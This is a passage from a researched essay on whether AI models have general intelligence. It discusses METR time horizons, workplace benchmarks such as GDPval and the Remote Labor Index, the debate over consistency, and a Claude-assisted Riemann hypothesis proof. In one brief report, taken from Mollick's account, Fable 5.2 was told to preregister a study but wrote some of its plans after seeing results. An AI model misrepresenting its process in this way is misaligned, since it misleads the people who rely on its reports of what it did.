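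The standard harness hid much of Astra's ability to work out unfamiliar rules, but that ability may not carry over to less tidy settings. ARC Prize notes that its games have deterministic mechanics, closed-ended goals and a tightly bounded format. The games also don't involve people who give vague instructions or change their minds.

### How long a task can be

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do by themselves, studies longer tasks. It measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person needs. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

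Suppose h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls. The chance of completing a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

At t = h, the curve gives p = 50%. Setting p to 80% gives t = h / 4^(1/b), so if b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, roughly fits this. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its 50% horizon as at least 16 hours, and *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours.

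| Success rate required | Longest task, if h is 16 hours and b is 1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 95% | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

The bottom rows depend heavily on the shape of the curve and shouldn't be treated as measurements, but they show how a model with a horizon of two working days can still fail short tasks often enough to annoy its user. A horizon also doesn't show whether a model fails the same fifth of tasks every time; only repeated attempts can.

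According to Metavert, METR thinks its current suite can measure up to about 16 hours, since only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* had already described the suite as nearly saturated. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR expanded the suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

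METR's tasks are much longer than exam questions, but like exam questions, they are self-contained and well specified. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they were designed this way to be fair to both people and machines. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or an outside contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

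A reviewer of METR's method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, thinks the most important question about any long task is whether it has a "test oracle", a program that can tell whether the result is right. He expects models to complete month-long tasks half the time within five years if there is a test oracle, but without one, correctness is ambiguous and there is nobody to judge the result. He cites a METR study of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, which found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed the automatic tests.

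### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

A record of what happens when people use models for their own jobs would be a better guide to work without an answer key. OpenAI published such data in September 2026, showing month by month how often its models succeeded at tasks of various lengths inside the company. Google released a similar chart for a single period with Gemini 4 Argon, and in November OpenAI published a longer series with a revised method.

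Naam, writing that November, reads the data as showing 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. He thinks this discredits the charts of rising time horizons, at least as descriptions of real work. By his calculation, estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and the estimate in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of very fast progress, is more than 100 times too long.

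The multiples of 33 and 41 imply benchmark horizons of about 9 hours and 6 hours (33 × 16 minutes and 41 × 9 minutes). METR didn't measure these horizons; they come from a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's figure for Mythos Preview was 4 hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 27 times Google's 9. Even these lower multiples are large, and the true multiples may lie between the two sets because newer models would probably do better than Mythos Preview on METR's tasks.

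Much of the remaining gap may come from differences in how people measure task length. METR times skilled newcomers, and Naam accepts an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. If the companies' figures reflect how long their own researchers would take, a 16-minute task at OpenAI could be up to 160 minutes long on METR's scale. Naam's multiples would then shrink to about 3 and 4, so a factor of ten could account for most of the gap, though he is right that it doesn't close it. If insiders are typically only three times faster, the multiples stay above ten.

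People also give models tasks that are unclear or impossible, and tools break. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this and says the uncertainty hardly changes his conclusions, but an 80% horizon is very sensitive to such tasks. On METR's curve with b at 1, the measured 80% horizon falls by half if 10% of the tasks are impossible and by three quarters if 15% are. At 20% there is no 80% horizon, because the model can't succeed on 80% of tasks of any length. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive, falling by only a fifth when 10% of tasks are impossible. A small error in the estimated share of impossible tasks could therefore easily halve or double the 16 minutes. Naam describes no such correction for Google, which makes the two companies' figures hard to compare.

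Which failures to excuse is also debatable. A failure caused by an impossible task or a broken tool is not evidence about the model. A failure on an unclear request can be, because a good colleague would ask what the person meant. Exams don't test how someone handles unclear requests, so removing every ambiguous task would make the data more like an exam again.

The trend is harder to interpret than the level. Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. But researchers choose which tasks to give the models, and if they give better models harder problems that take the same time, success at a given length may stay flat while the models improve. Five months is also a short period for judging an exponential trend.

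A model with a short horizon can still be useful, because its user can check its work and try again. Naam himself reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal index of its models' capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and that AI-assisted research probably caused most of the acceleration. He contrasts this with an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

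Naam's main point still holds in a weaker form despite these objections. Performance on well-specified tasks overstates performance on the tasks researchers actually have. The overstatement could be a factor of three or thirty, depending mostly on how much faster insiders are than newcomers.

### Office tasks and freelance projects

Software research is a narrow kind of work, and the people who do it are unusually good at using AI. Two benchmarks cover a wider range of paid work, and AI does far better on one than on the other.

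*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. People with an average of 14 years' experience in their industries built the tasks. The examples in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) include preparing a quote for medical equipment from a price list and compiling an investigator's report on an insurance claim. Human experts compare a model's work with a professional's and pick the better piece or declare a tie.

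The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses projects that clients had already paid for. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that 550 projects were collected from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and 240 were kept. They include an animated advertisement for a tree-care company and a redesigned engagement ring with realistic images. Three evaluators compare each AI result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. They agree 94.4% of the time, but because almost every project fails, they would agree on most of them by chance.

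| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks that experts devised | Past freelance projects |
| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | Design, 3D models, video, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Judges | Experts, against a professional's work | Trained evaluators, against a professional's work |
| Leading score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, as of February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

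The GDPval figure combines 60% wins and 14% ties. More recent GDPval results come from Artificial Analysis (2026), whose version of the test compares models only with one another, not with professionals. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than Claude Fable 5.1, needing 24 turns per task instead of 60.

If two professionals are equally good, each will match or beat the other at least half the time, but not always, so parity on either benchmark is a score below 100%. A score of 74% on GDPval is therefore better than parity with the professionals on those tasks. A score of 15.8% on the RLI is well short of parity, though the gap is smaller than a comparison with 100% suggests.

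GPT-5.2 won or tied on 71% of GDPval tasks and managed 2.5% of RLI projects, so the difference doesn't come from comparing an older model with a newer one, though GPT-5.2 ran at a lower effort setting on the RLI. The length of the projects doesn't seem to explain it either. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models do no worse on RLI projects that took people longer, and if anything slightly better. Transcribing music is quick for a skilled person, but models still fail at it, while they finish some digital art that would take a person hours. This is also a problem for time horizons, which assume that tasks that take people longer are harder for machines. That may be true of software but not of work in general.

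The type of output explains more. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, which suit language models, while RLI projects need a result that someone can judge by looking or listening. In the early RLI runs, 45.6% of the failures involved amateurish quality and 35.7% involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped short. The models succeeded mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and finding data. The tools also caused some of the difficulty. Brand and Burnham note that Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux desktop some agents used, so those agents had to use less capable programs.

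The RLI's low scores aren't evidence that models can't cope with messy settings, because its projects are rather tidy. Both benchmarks supply only the relevant information and allow the model a single submission, and the RLI excludes work that needs direct contact with a client. In a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, tasks in banking, consulting and law come with folders full of irrelevant and half-finished files. In February the best model scored 30%, although the tasks took experts only about two hours. But the tasks were also revised to make them harder for models, so the clutter may not be the reason for the low score.

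Dhar and colleagues define generality as expected performance over a range of tasks, which helps to explain how both results can be right. Expected performance depends on how often each kind of task appears. GDPval gives each of its 44 occupations 30 tasks, while the RLI uses work that freelancers had sold and evaluators could inspect. Neither mixture represents work as a whole, and an average over the two would be no more meaningful than either.

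### A better agent or a better workshop?

In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent completed 2.5% of projects. That figure rose to 15.8% in less than a year, but the test conditions also changed. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. The July 2026 runs allowed up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual limit, because it costs more to run.

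The workshop accounts for only part of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 scored under 4% after the first round of improvements. In the July runs, which covered 240 projects, Fable 5 completed 38 (15.8%) and Opus 4.8 completed 20 (8.3%), a gap that chance would rarely produce. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, from 218 projects, with 14.6% as the worst case. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, only five projects behind Opus 4.8, which is too small a difference to rank the two.

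The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for four earlier agents matched the human one, then gave it work from newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are weak at using 3D software. Tasks without an answer key require models to check work as well as produce it, and here their ability to check had not kept up with their ability to produce.

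### What has narrowed since 2025

Unfamiliar rules no longer hinder models much, at least in a closed game with a good memory. Models now finish about one creative project in six, up from almost none, and by early 2026 they were already winning most comparisons on well-specified office tasks. Progress is less clear on work where the worker has to find out what the job requires.

Epoch AI tested this on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In an earlier attempt, AI had failed every task that one Epoch researcher tried from his own job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra now earned 65% of the marks on average. They designed the tasks to require gathering context and using tools, and marked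 the results by the standards they apply to colleagues.

A report missing a third of its requirements may have to be sent back, so a mark of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work was usable. In November the institute tested six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its own capabilities index. Eleven tasks at one research institute are a small sample, and the markers have an obvious interest in the result. Still, the same models already score close to full marks on exams.

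Dealing with other people is the hardest part of work to assess, because the tests mostly leave it out. Even Ethan Mollick's favourable verdict on Fable 5.2, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing), uses a definition of AGI that excludes it. A freelancer who gets a vague brief usually asks the client to clarify it. None of the agents on GDPval or the RLI could do that, so their scores don't measure whether a model asks for clarification when it should.

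## Whether general intelligence requires consistency

The best current systems do worse when they have to succeed every time, learn little that lasts from their users, and fail at much of the paid work people do on a computer. This shows that they lack general intelligence only if general intelligence requires consistency, which is the first premise of the consistency argument. More benchmarks can't settle whether that premise is true. But nearly everyone accepts that people are generally intelligent, so a requirement that most people would fail is too strict.

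### Olympiad gold and elementary mistakes

The best-known defender of this premise is Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that AI systems can reach gold-medal standard in international mathematics competitions and still make simple errors if a question is phrased differently. According to NDTV, he argued that a truly general intelligence would not be so uneven. He had already said that Gemini "still makes simple mistakes in high school maths", as quoted in Firstpost's *‘Jagged intelligence’* (2025), and that chatbots couldn't play decent chess, in an interview transcribed in Versolexis' *The future of intelligence*.

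Hassabis's mathematical example is a good one because olympiad mathematics depends on elementary mathematics. A surgeon who can't sing is no worse a surgeon, since surgery doesn't depend on singing. But if a system wins gold and then gets a simple sum wrong, we might wonder whether it found its proofs without knowing what a person would need to know. Failing a reworded problem raises a similar doubt, because someone who understands a problem should recognise it in different words. The premise is therefore most plausible as the claim that a general intelligence able to do a hard task can also do the simpler tasks that the hard one depends on, however they are worded.

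People don't always meet even this requirement. According to a well-known story, Alexander Grothendieck, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century, once offered 57 as an example of a prime number, although it is 3 × 19.

Rewording a problem affects people's answers too. In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To find out whether the rule is false, you must turn over A and 7, and usually fewer than one person in ten gets this right. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox replaced the letters and numbers with drinks and ages, and changed the rule to say that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. About three-quarters of their students correctly chose to check the beer drinker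 and the 16-year-old. Some psychologists think that catching rule-breakers is a different task from testing whether a rule is true, but many of the rewordings that researchers give to models can raise the same doubt.

Hassabis could reply that people still get most elementary questions right, however they are worded. That's reasonable, but it makes the requirement a matter of degree. Failures on easy questions must be rare, or no more common than in people. His example is also weaker than it was, because the best models were about as accurate as the human raters, if not more so, on a single attempt at the easy questions in Kelly and colleagues' exam.

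Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, from October 2026, still lists consistency among the problems he thinks researchers must solve first. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* gives his definition of AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. No single person has all of them, so he presumably means those a human brain could acquire with the right training. Someone who never learned calculus would still count as generally intelligent, because she could have learned it. On this reading, the ability to learn matters more than being equally capable across tasks at any one time, so a model's fixed weights are a more serious problem than its occasional wrong sums.

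### Nobody is good at everything

In the February 2026 *Nature* essay "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?", Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argue that it does. According to Johnson, who described the essay for the University of California, they look for breadth (abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those domains). They don't require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike design or superhuman ability.

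Their case against a strict consistency requirement is simple.

1. Individual people are generally intelligent.
2. No person is expert at everything or free of error.
3. So general intelligence requires neither universal expertise nor freedom from error.

If people are generally intelligent, this argument is sound and defeats the absolute form of the consistency premise. But *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) questions whether humans are truly general and calls AGI a flawed concept. Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, co-wrote the paper. If people aren't generally intelligent, the consistency premise might be true, but inconsistency would no longer distinguish machines from people.

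Chen and his co-authors likewise argue that making things up doesn't disqualify a machine, since people have false memories and fall for illusions. This shows that some errors are compatible with general intelligence, but not that every pattern of errors is. In Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion of the essay among philosophers, Elisa Freschi objects that machines make completely different kinds of mistakes from people. Another commenter notes that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her answers may be weak, and thinks a language model's errors are completely unpredictable. That is too strong, since Rabanser and colleagues found recent models better at judging their overall chance of success, though not always at telling which of their answers were wrong.

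The essay's point that humans are imperfect isn't enough to support its positive conclusion. The essay starts by defining a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, in a passage quoted by commenters on Daily Nous. That is much more demanding than having breadth and depth, because "almost all" leaves little room for gaps. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the essay, objects that it slips from general intelligence to AGI. This matters because human imperfection supports a modest standard of general intelligence, not the much higher standard set by defining AGI as the ability to do almost everything people can do.

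The essay also relies on the exam argument. It sorts evidence into three levels. The first is adequate conversation, the second includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, and the third is revolutionary discovery. Chen and his co-authors say that leading models have reached the first two, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

We take Olympiad gold as evidence of wide ability in a teenager, but we also know that the teenager is a person. The same result is weaker evidence in a system whose developers trained it to do mathematics. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who commented on Daily Nous, compares this to shopping for fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If you learned that many people had been making imitation apples, a glance would no longer be enough, and you wouldn't be prejudiced for looking more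 closely.

### A reply and its evidence

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* is a longer version of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's reply to the essay in *Nature*. They accept that a general intelligence would presumably do well on benchmarks, but deny that doing well on benchmarks makes a system generally intelligent. Benchmarks test narrow skills without real-world context, and developers have financial reasons to train for them. In their view, the core properties of general intelligence are flexibility, generality and reliability, which current systems lack.

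They are right that benchmark success doesn't entail reliability, since the repeated-attempt tests show that a model can have a high average and still fail unpredictably. It is less clear whether reliability is part of the meaning of general intelligence. They cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition as having robustness at its core, but its formula is only a weighted sum of expected rewards. An agent that succeeds half the time in every environment gets the same total as one that always succeeds in environments carrying half the weight and always fails in the rest. The definition therefore measures success across many environments without penalising inconsistency as such.

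Much of their evidence was already old when they used it. They rely on two 2023 studies of jobs to argue that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical occupations. Those studies estimated which jobs language models might affect, and they predate every system that now leads the benchmarks. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years is a forecast that depends on how many firms use AI and for what, so a low figure doesn't show that AI lacks ability. A 2025 study of medical models is better evidence. The models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after minor changes. This suggests that shortcuts produced some of the correct answers, at least in the models of that time.

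Newer results support their claim that reliability is still lacking better than the evidence they give for it does. GPT-6 Astra completed fewer than half of ShellBench's everyday tasks in all three runs, and none of the models that Epoch AI tried on its staff's work in November met its standard for an employee.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that similar behaviour can come from different inner processes. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons could do this even with new photographs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that this doesn't show abstraction or flexible reasoning. But to find out what the pigeons lacked, a researcher would have to give them other tests, such as photographs with the parts of the body rearranged. The experiment is therefore a reason to test behaviour more widely, but it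 doesn't show that behaviour is useless as evidence of ability.

The same goes for a 2025 study of how people and models rate news sources. They often agreed but used different criteria, and when the evidence was mixed, people tended to withhold judgement while models gave confident answers. Using different criteria isn't a defect in itself, but overconfidence is a defect that matters to anyone relying on the ratings.

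Maudlin gives a purer version of the argument from inner process. In principle, a huge look-up table could store a good reply to everything anyone might type, and nobody would call the table intelligent. No such table could exist in practice, because an alphabet of 30 symbols allows more than 10⁷³⁸ messages of 500 characters, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin says that this doesn't matter, because the example is about what intelligence means. He also cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

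Even if Maudlin is right about the table, his example doesn't help the consistency argument. The table would give the right answer every time, however the question was worded, so it doesn't lack consistency. Someone who thinks intelligence requires the right inner process should deny that a perfectly consistent machine with the wrong process is intelligent, and may have to accept that an erratic machine with the right process is.

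### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or can do, from performance, which is what they do on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in the 1960s, partly because fluent speakers make mistakes in a language they know well. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines, and argued that a fair comparison should put both under similar constraints.

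Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two ways in which a human point of view can distort judgements of language models. People may fail to notice that an obstacle is hiding a model's ability, because the same obstacle wouldn't trouble a person. They may also dismiss a model's method merely because people don't use it.

People's mistakes show why competence needs to be distinguished from performance. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads at their ends, pointing outward on one line and inward on the other, and one line looks longer even to people who have just measured both. People reliably fail this very easy question, but nobody concludes that they can't compare lengths, because they get it right with a ruler. Similarly, a doctor at the end of a night shift may get a calculation wrong that she would get right after some sleep, because tiredness has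 affected her performance but not her competence.

Some savants can name the day of the week for any date in several centuries but need help with everyday tasks such as shopping. Their skill is real, but it would be a mistake to infer wide ability from it.

Similar cases occur with models. GPT-5's difficulty with the box-opening test was in seeing the boxes, not in planning. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded Astra's reasoning, which hid much of what the model could do. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think gave right answers to the snail problem, but its reasoning was wrong. A score alone would have made the first two models look less able than they were, and the third more able.

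A question that spread online is harder to classify. The Indian Express reports that Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They recommended walking. They may have been unable to work out that the car had to go too, or they may have been able to but answered the much more common question about short trips. Asking a chatbot where the car would be after the walk would help distinguish these explanations. If it then corrected its answer, it had the knowledge but didn't use it. In either case, following the advice would have left Weeraman at the shop without his car, so someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot should care about its performance regardless of its competence.

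The distinction can also be misused to explain away unwelcome results. A defender can blame any failure on the format, and a critic can attribute any success to a shortcut. Both should have to identify the specific cause and test it. A failure caused by the format should disappear when the format changes, and a success caused by a shortcut should disappear when the shortcut no longer works. If changing the format provides help, that help must not give away the answer, and it must be help that a competent person could do without or would also receive.

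This suggests a more defensible version of Hassabis's requirement, in which a system can have general intelligence despite occasional lapses and failures with an obvious outside cause. A failure on an easy task counts against the system if it persists under fair conditions, especially if the system's harder successes are supposed to depend on the same skill. One such failure would show that the system lacks that skill, but showing that it isn't general would take many failures across different kinds of task.

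### Jagged AGI

The Indian Express credits Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, with the term "jagged intelligence" for AI's uneven abilities. In 2024 he contrasted AI with the human brain, in which many abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. François Chollet thinks the unevenness shows that AI has many skills but no general intelligence. Others agree that AI's abilities are uneven but disagree with his conclusion.

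Ethan Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. By this standard, he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". In One Useful Thing, he describes several long and unusual tasks he gave it.

| Task | What Fable 5.2 did | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a small light-up keyboard into a games console | Worked out the controls from the code of two apps and wrote six games on the first try | Nothing that he mentions |
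| Start a business earning at least $20,000 a year | Screened 22 ideas, then read public agendas from 201 local governments for a sales newsletter | Assumed that infrastructure not yet in place would be easy to create |
| Recreate W. H. Auden's 1941 literature course | Covered 35 major works, with no major errors that he could find | First version joyless, second childish; explained some poems without considering what Auden had said about them |
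| Do original research on entrepreneurship | Found that company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1 | Paper ran to 182 pages and was not publishable; it did not actually preregister the study |

Mollick says the unevenness is no longer about simple errors or invented facts. In the Auden course, the model fixed each problem in minutes but had not noticed the problems itself. He isn't sure whether to blame the model, his own instructions or a difference in taste. The missing preregistration is more clear-cut. Mollick had explicitly asked Fable to preregister, which means committing to the hypothesis and methods before seeing the results, but it wrote some of its plans after earlier results were in. A PhD student who did that would be in trouble even if the research design were clever.

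Mollick chose and judged the tasks himself, and he stopped the business before it opened, so nobody knows whether Fable could have run it. Still, the trials are good evidence that a system can do something original even if it does badly at some things people find easy. Hassabis's example also looks dated, since the weaknesses Mollick found were in judgement and self-criticism, not elementary mathematics.

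Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, draws a different conclusion from the same unevenness. At the New Delhi summit he said that waiting for an "AGI moment" makes little sense if systems' skills stay uneven. Das, in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills*, quotes his prediction of systems that are "extremely stupid and weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands". He was speaking about risk, and he is right that a system can be dangerous without being consistent, since one that can find security flaws is a threat even if it fails at simple tasks.

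Bengio's point about a single moment follows if different abilities reach human level at different times. Suppose mathematics gets there in 2025, programming in 2026 and lasting memory in 2031. On a definition that requires all three, AGI arrives in 2031, but by then the system has been far better than people at mathematics for years, and most of the effects on the world may have come earlier. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly criticises the familiar scale from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence, because a single scale has no good place for a system that is above human level in one respect and below it in another. A definition of AGI can still pick out a definite threshold, so the term isn't meaningless, as Bengio suggests it is, but crossing that threshold may not be the important event.

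### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 AI contributed to a far greater achievement than olympiad gold. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of a function closely linked to the prime numbers, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If true, it puts a tight limit on the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below any given number.

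*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) points out that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code rather than an ordinary paper. Lean is a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The proof has passed unusually strong checks. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certifies it on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a standard library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland at MIT ran his own checks and found that the main theorems relied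 only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

There is now little reason to doubt that the proof is correct, but official recognition will take longer. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. People also still have to understand the proof. That may be getting easier, since thezvi reports that Anthropic has used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

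The division of credit is less certain. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with choosing the length of a chain of constructions in the argument, and that he admits limited mastery of some of the mathematics. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". But he is a serious number theorist and worked with Claude for months. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says of November's results in general that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Alpöge also works for the company that sells Claude, although this doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

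The proof is much better evidence of ability than an exam mark. Claude can't have memorised it, because no earlier proof existed, and couldn't have succeeded by guessing a final answer, because a computer checked every step. The *Nature* essay's third level of evidence is revolutionary discovery, which the essay did not claim that models had reached. A collaboration between a model and a mathematician has now arguably reached it.

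But the proof is weak evidence of consistency, because Lean rejects wrong steps and allows another try. The code has 175,187 modules. If attempts are independent, a system with a 99.99% chance of getting each module right and only one attempt at each would have about a one in 40 million chance of getting them all right. A system with only a 50% chance on each attempt, but a checker that allowed up to 30 attempts per module, would have a 99.98% chance of finishing them all. So an erratic system with a good checker can produce a flawless proof if someone has found the right strategy. The proof is therefore evidence of depth and of the ability to succeed at least once. Most work has no such checker, and an agent that deletes the wrong file may not get another try.

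Elon Musk said that the result showed superintelligence had arrived. In a reply that NDTV (2026) quotes, LeCun called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He pointed out that there were still no cars with level-5 autonomy, meaning cars that can drive themselves anywhere a person could. He said that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

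Other users answered that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. Both points are fair, but neither refutes LeCun. The cars operate only in certain areas, so they fall short of level 5. A system that needs billions of hours of driving data also seems to learn less efficiently than a teenager, even one with 17 years of experience. However, LeCun's example compares different systems, since Claude proved a theorem but has not been tested on driving. It also concerns physical skills, which many definitions of AGI leave out.

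Superintelligence usually means exceeding people in practically every domain, so LeCun can refute Musk by pointing to a few important domains where AI is still behind. That doesn't show that AI lacks general intelligence, because general intelligence doesn't require being better than people at everything.

### How much consistency each definition requires

The definitions of AGI differ in how they treat two kinds of inconsistency: being better at some kinds of task than others, and sometimes failing at a task the system can usually do.

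| Definition of AGI | Gaps it allows | Lapses it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: reward across all environments | Any, if strengths elsewhere make up for them | Any, since only the average counts |
| *Nature* essay: breadth and depth | About as many as a person has | About as many as a person makes |
| Mollick: as good as most experts at most computer tasks | A minority of tasks | As many as those experts make |
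| Morris and colleagues' "competent" level | Few below the median skilled adult | As many as the median skilled adult makes |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Jobs outside that majority | Few enough to outperform people at the job |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% across ten domains | None in those domains | Depends on how strictly graders mark |
| Hassabis: the brain's full cognitive range | None | Very few on elementary questions |

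Some of these entries are interpretations, because most of the definitions don't mention repeated attempts. Chollet's definition doesn't fit the table because it measures how efficiently a system learns, not how evenly it performs. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues come closest to making consistency part of the meaning of generality, since they require success on every kind of task up to some level of difficulty.

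Definitions also differ on whether a system must keep learning after release. Hendrycks and colleagues include this requirement through their memory domain, and Hassabis names it separately. A definition based on work requires it wherever the job does, though good notes may be an acceptable substitute. The *Nature* essay's standard of breadth and depth doesn't clearly require it.

Hassabis's definition of general intelligence requires consistency, and the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues requires it across domains. Legg and Hutter's definition does not require it. Most of the definitions in between require only that a general intelligence be about as consistent as the people it is supposed to match. None of them requires perfection on every attempt.

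The argument's second premise must then also compare models with people. Models clearly fall short of people in lasting memory when they have to work without notes. For repeated attempts at easy questions, we still lack a comparison with people, whose scores may be lower than we expect. Even Grothendieck reportedly gave 57 as an example of a prime number.

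## Designing a test of consistency

Testing whether machines are less consistent than people requires giving both the same tasks more than once, on different days and under different conditions. None of the benchmarks above does all of this. But researchers have proposed tests of general intelligence for decades, and some of their ideas are useful here.

### Tests that people have proposed

In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, a machine passes if people who exchange typed messages with it can't tell it from a person. Current models are good at this. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports that people who chatted for five minutes with both GPT-4.5 and another person took the model for the human 73% of the time. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, points to the older problem that programs in the Loebner Prize, a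 competition based on Turing's test, had to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges.

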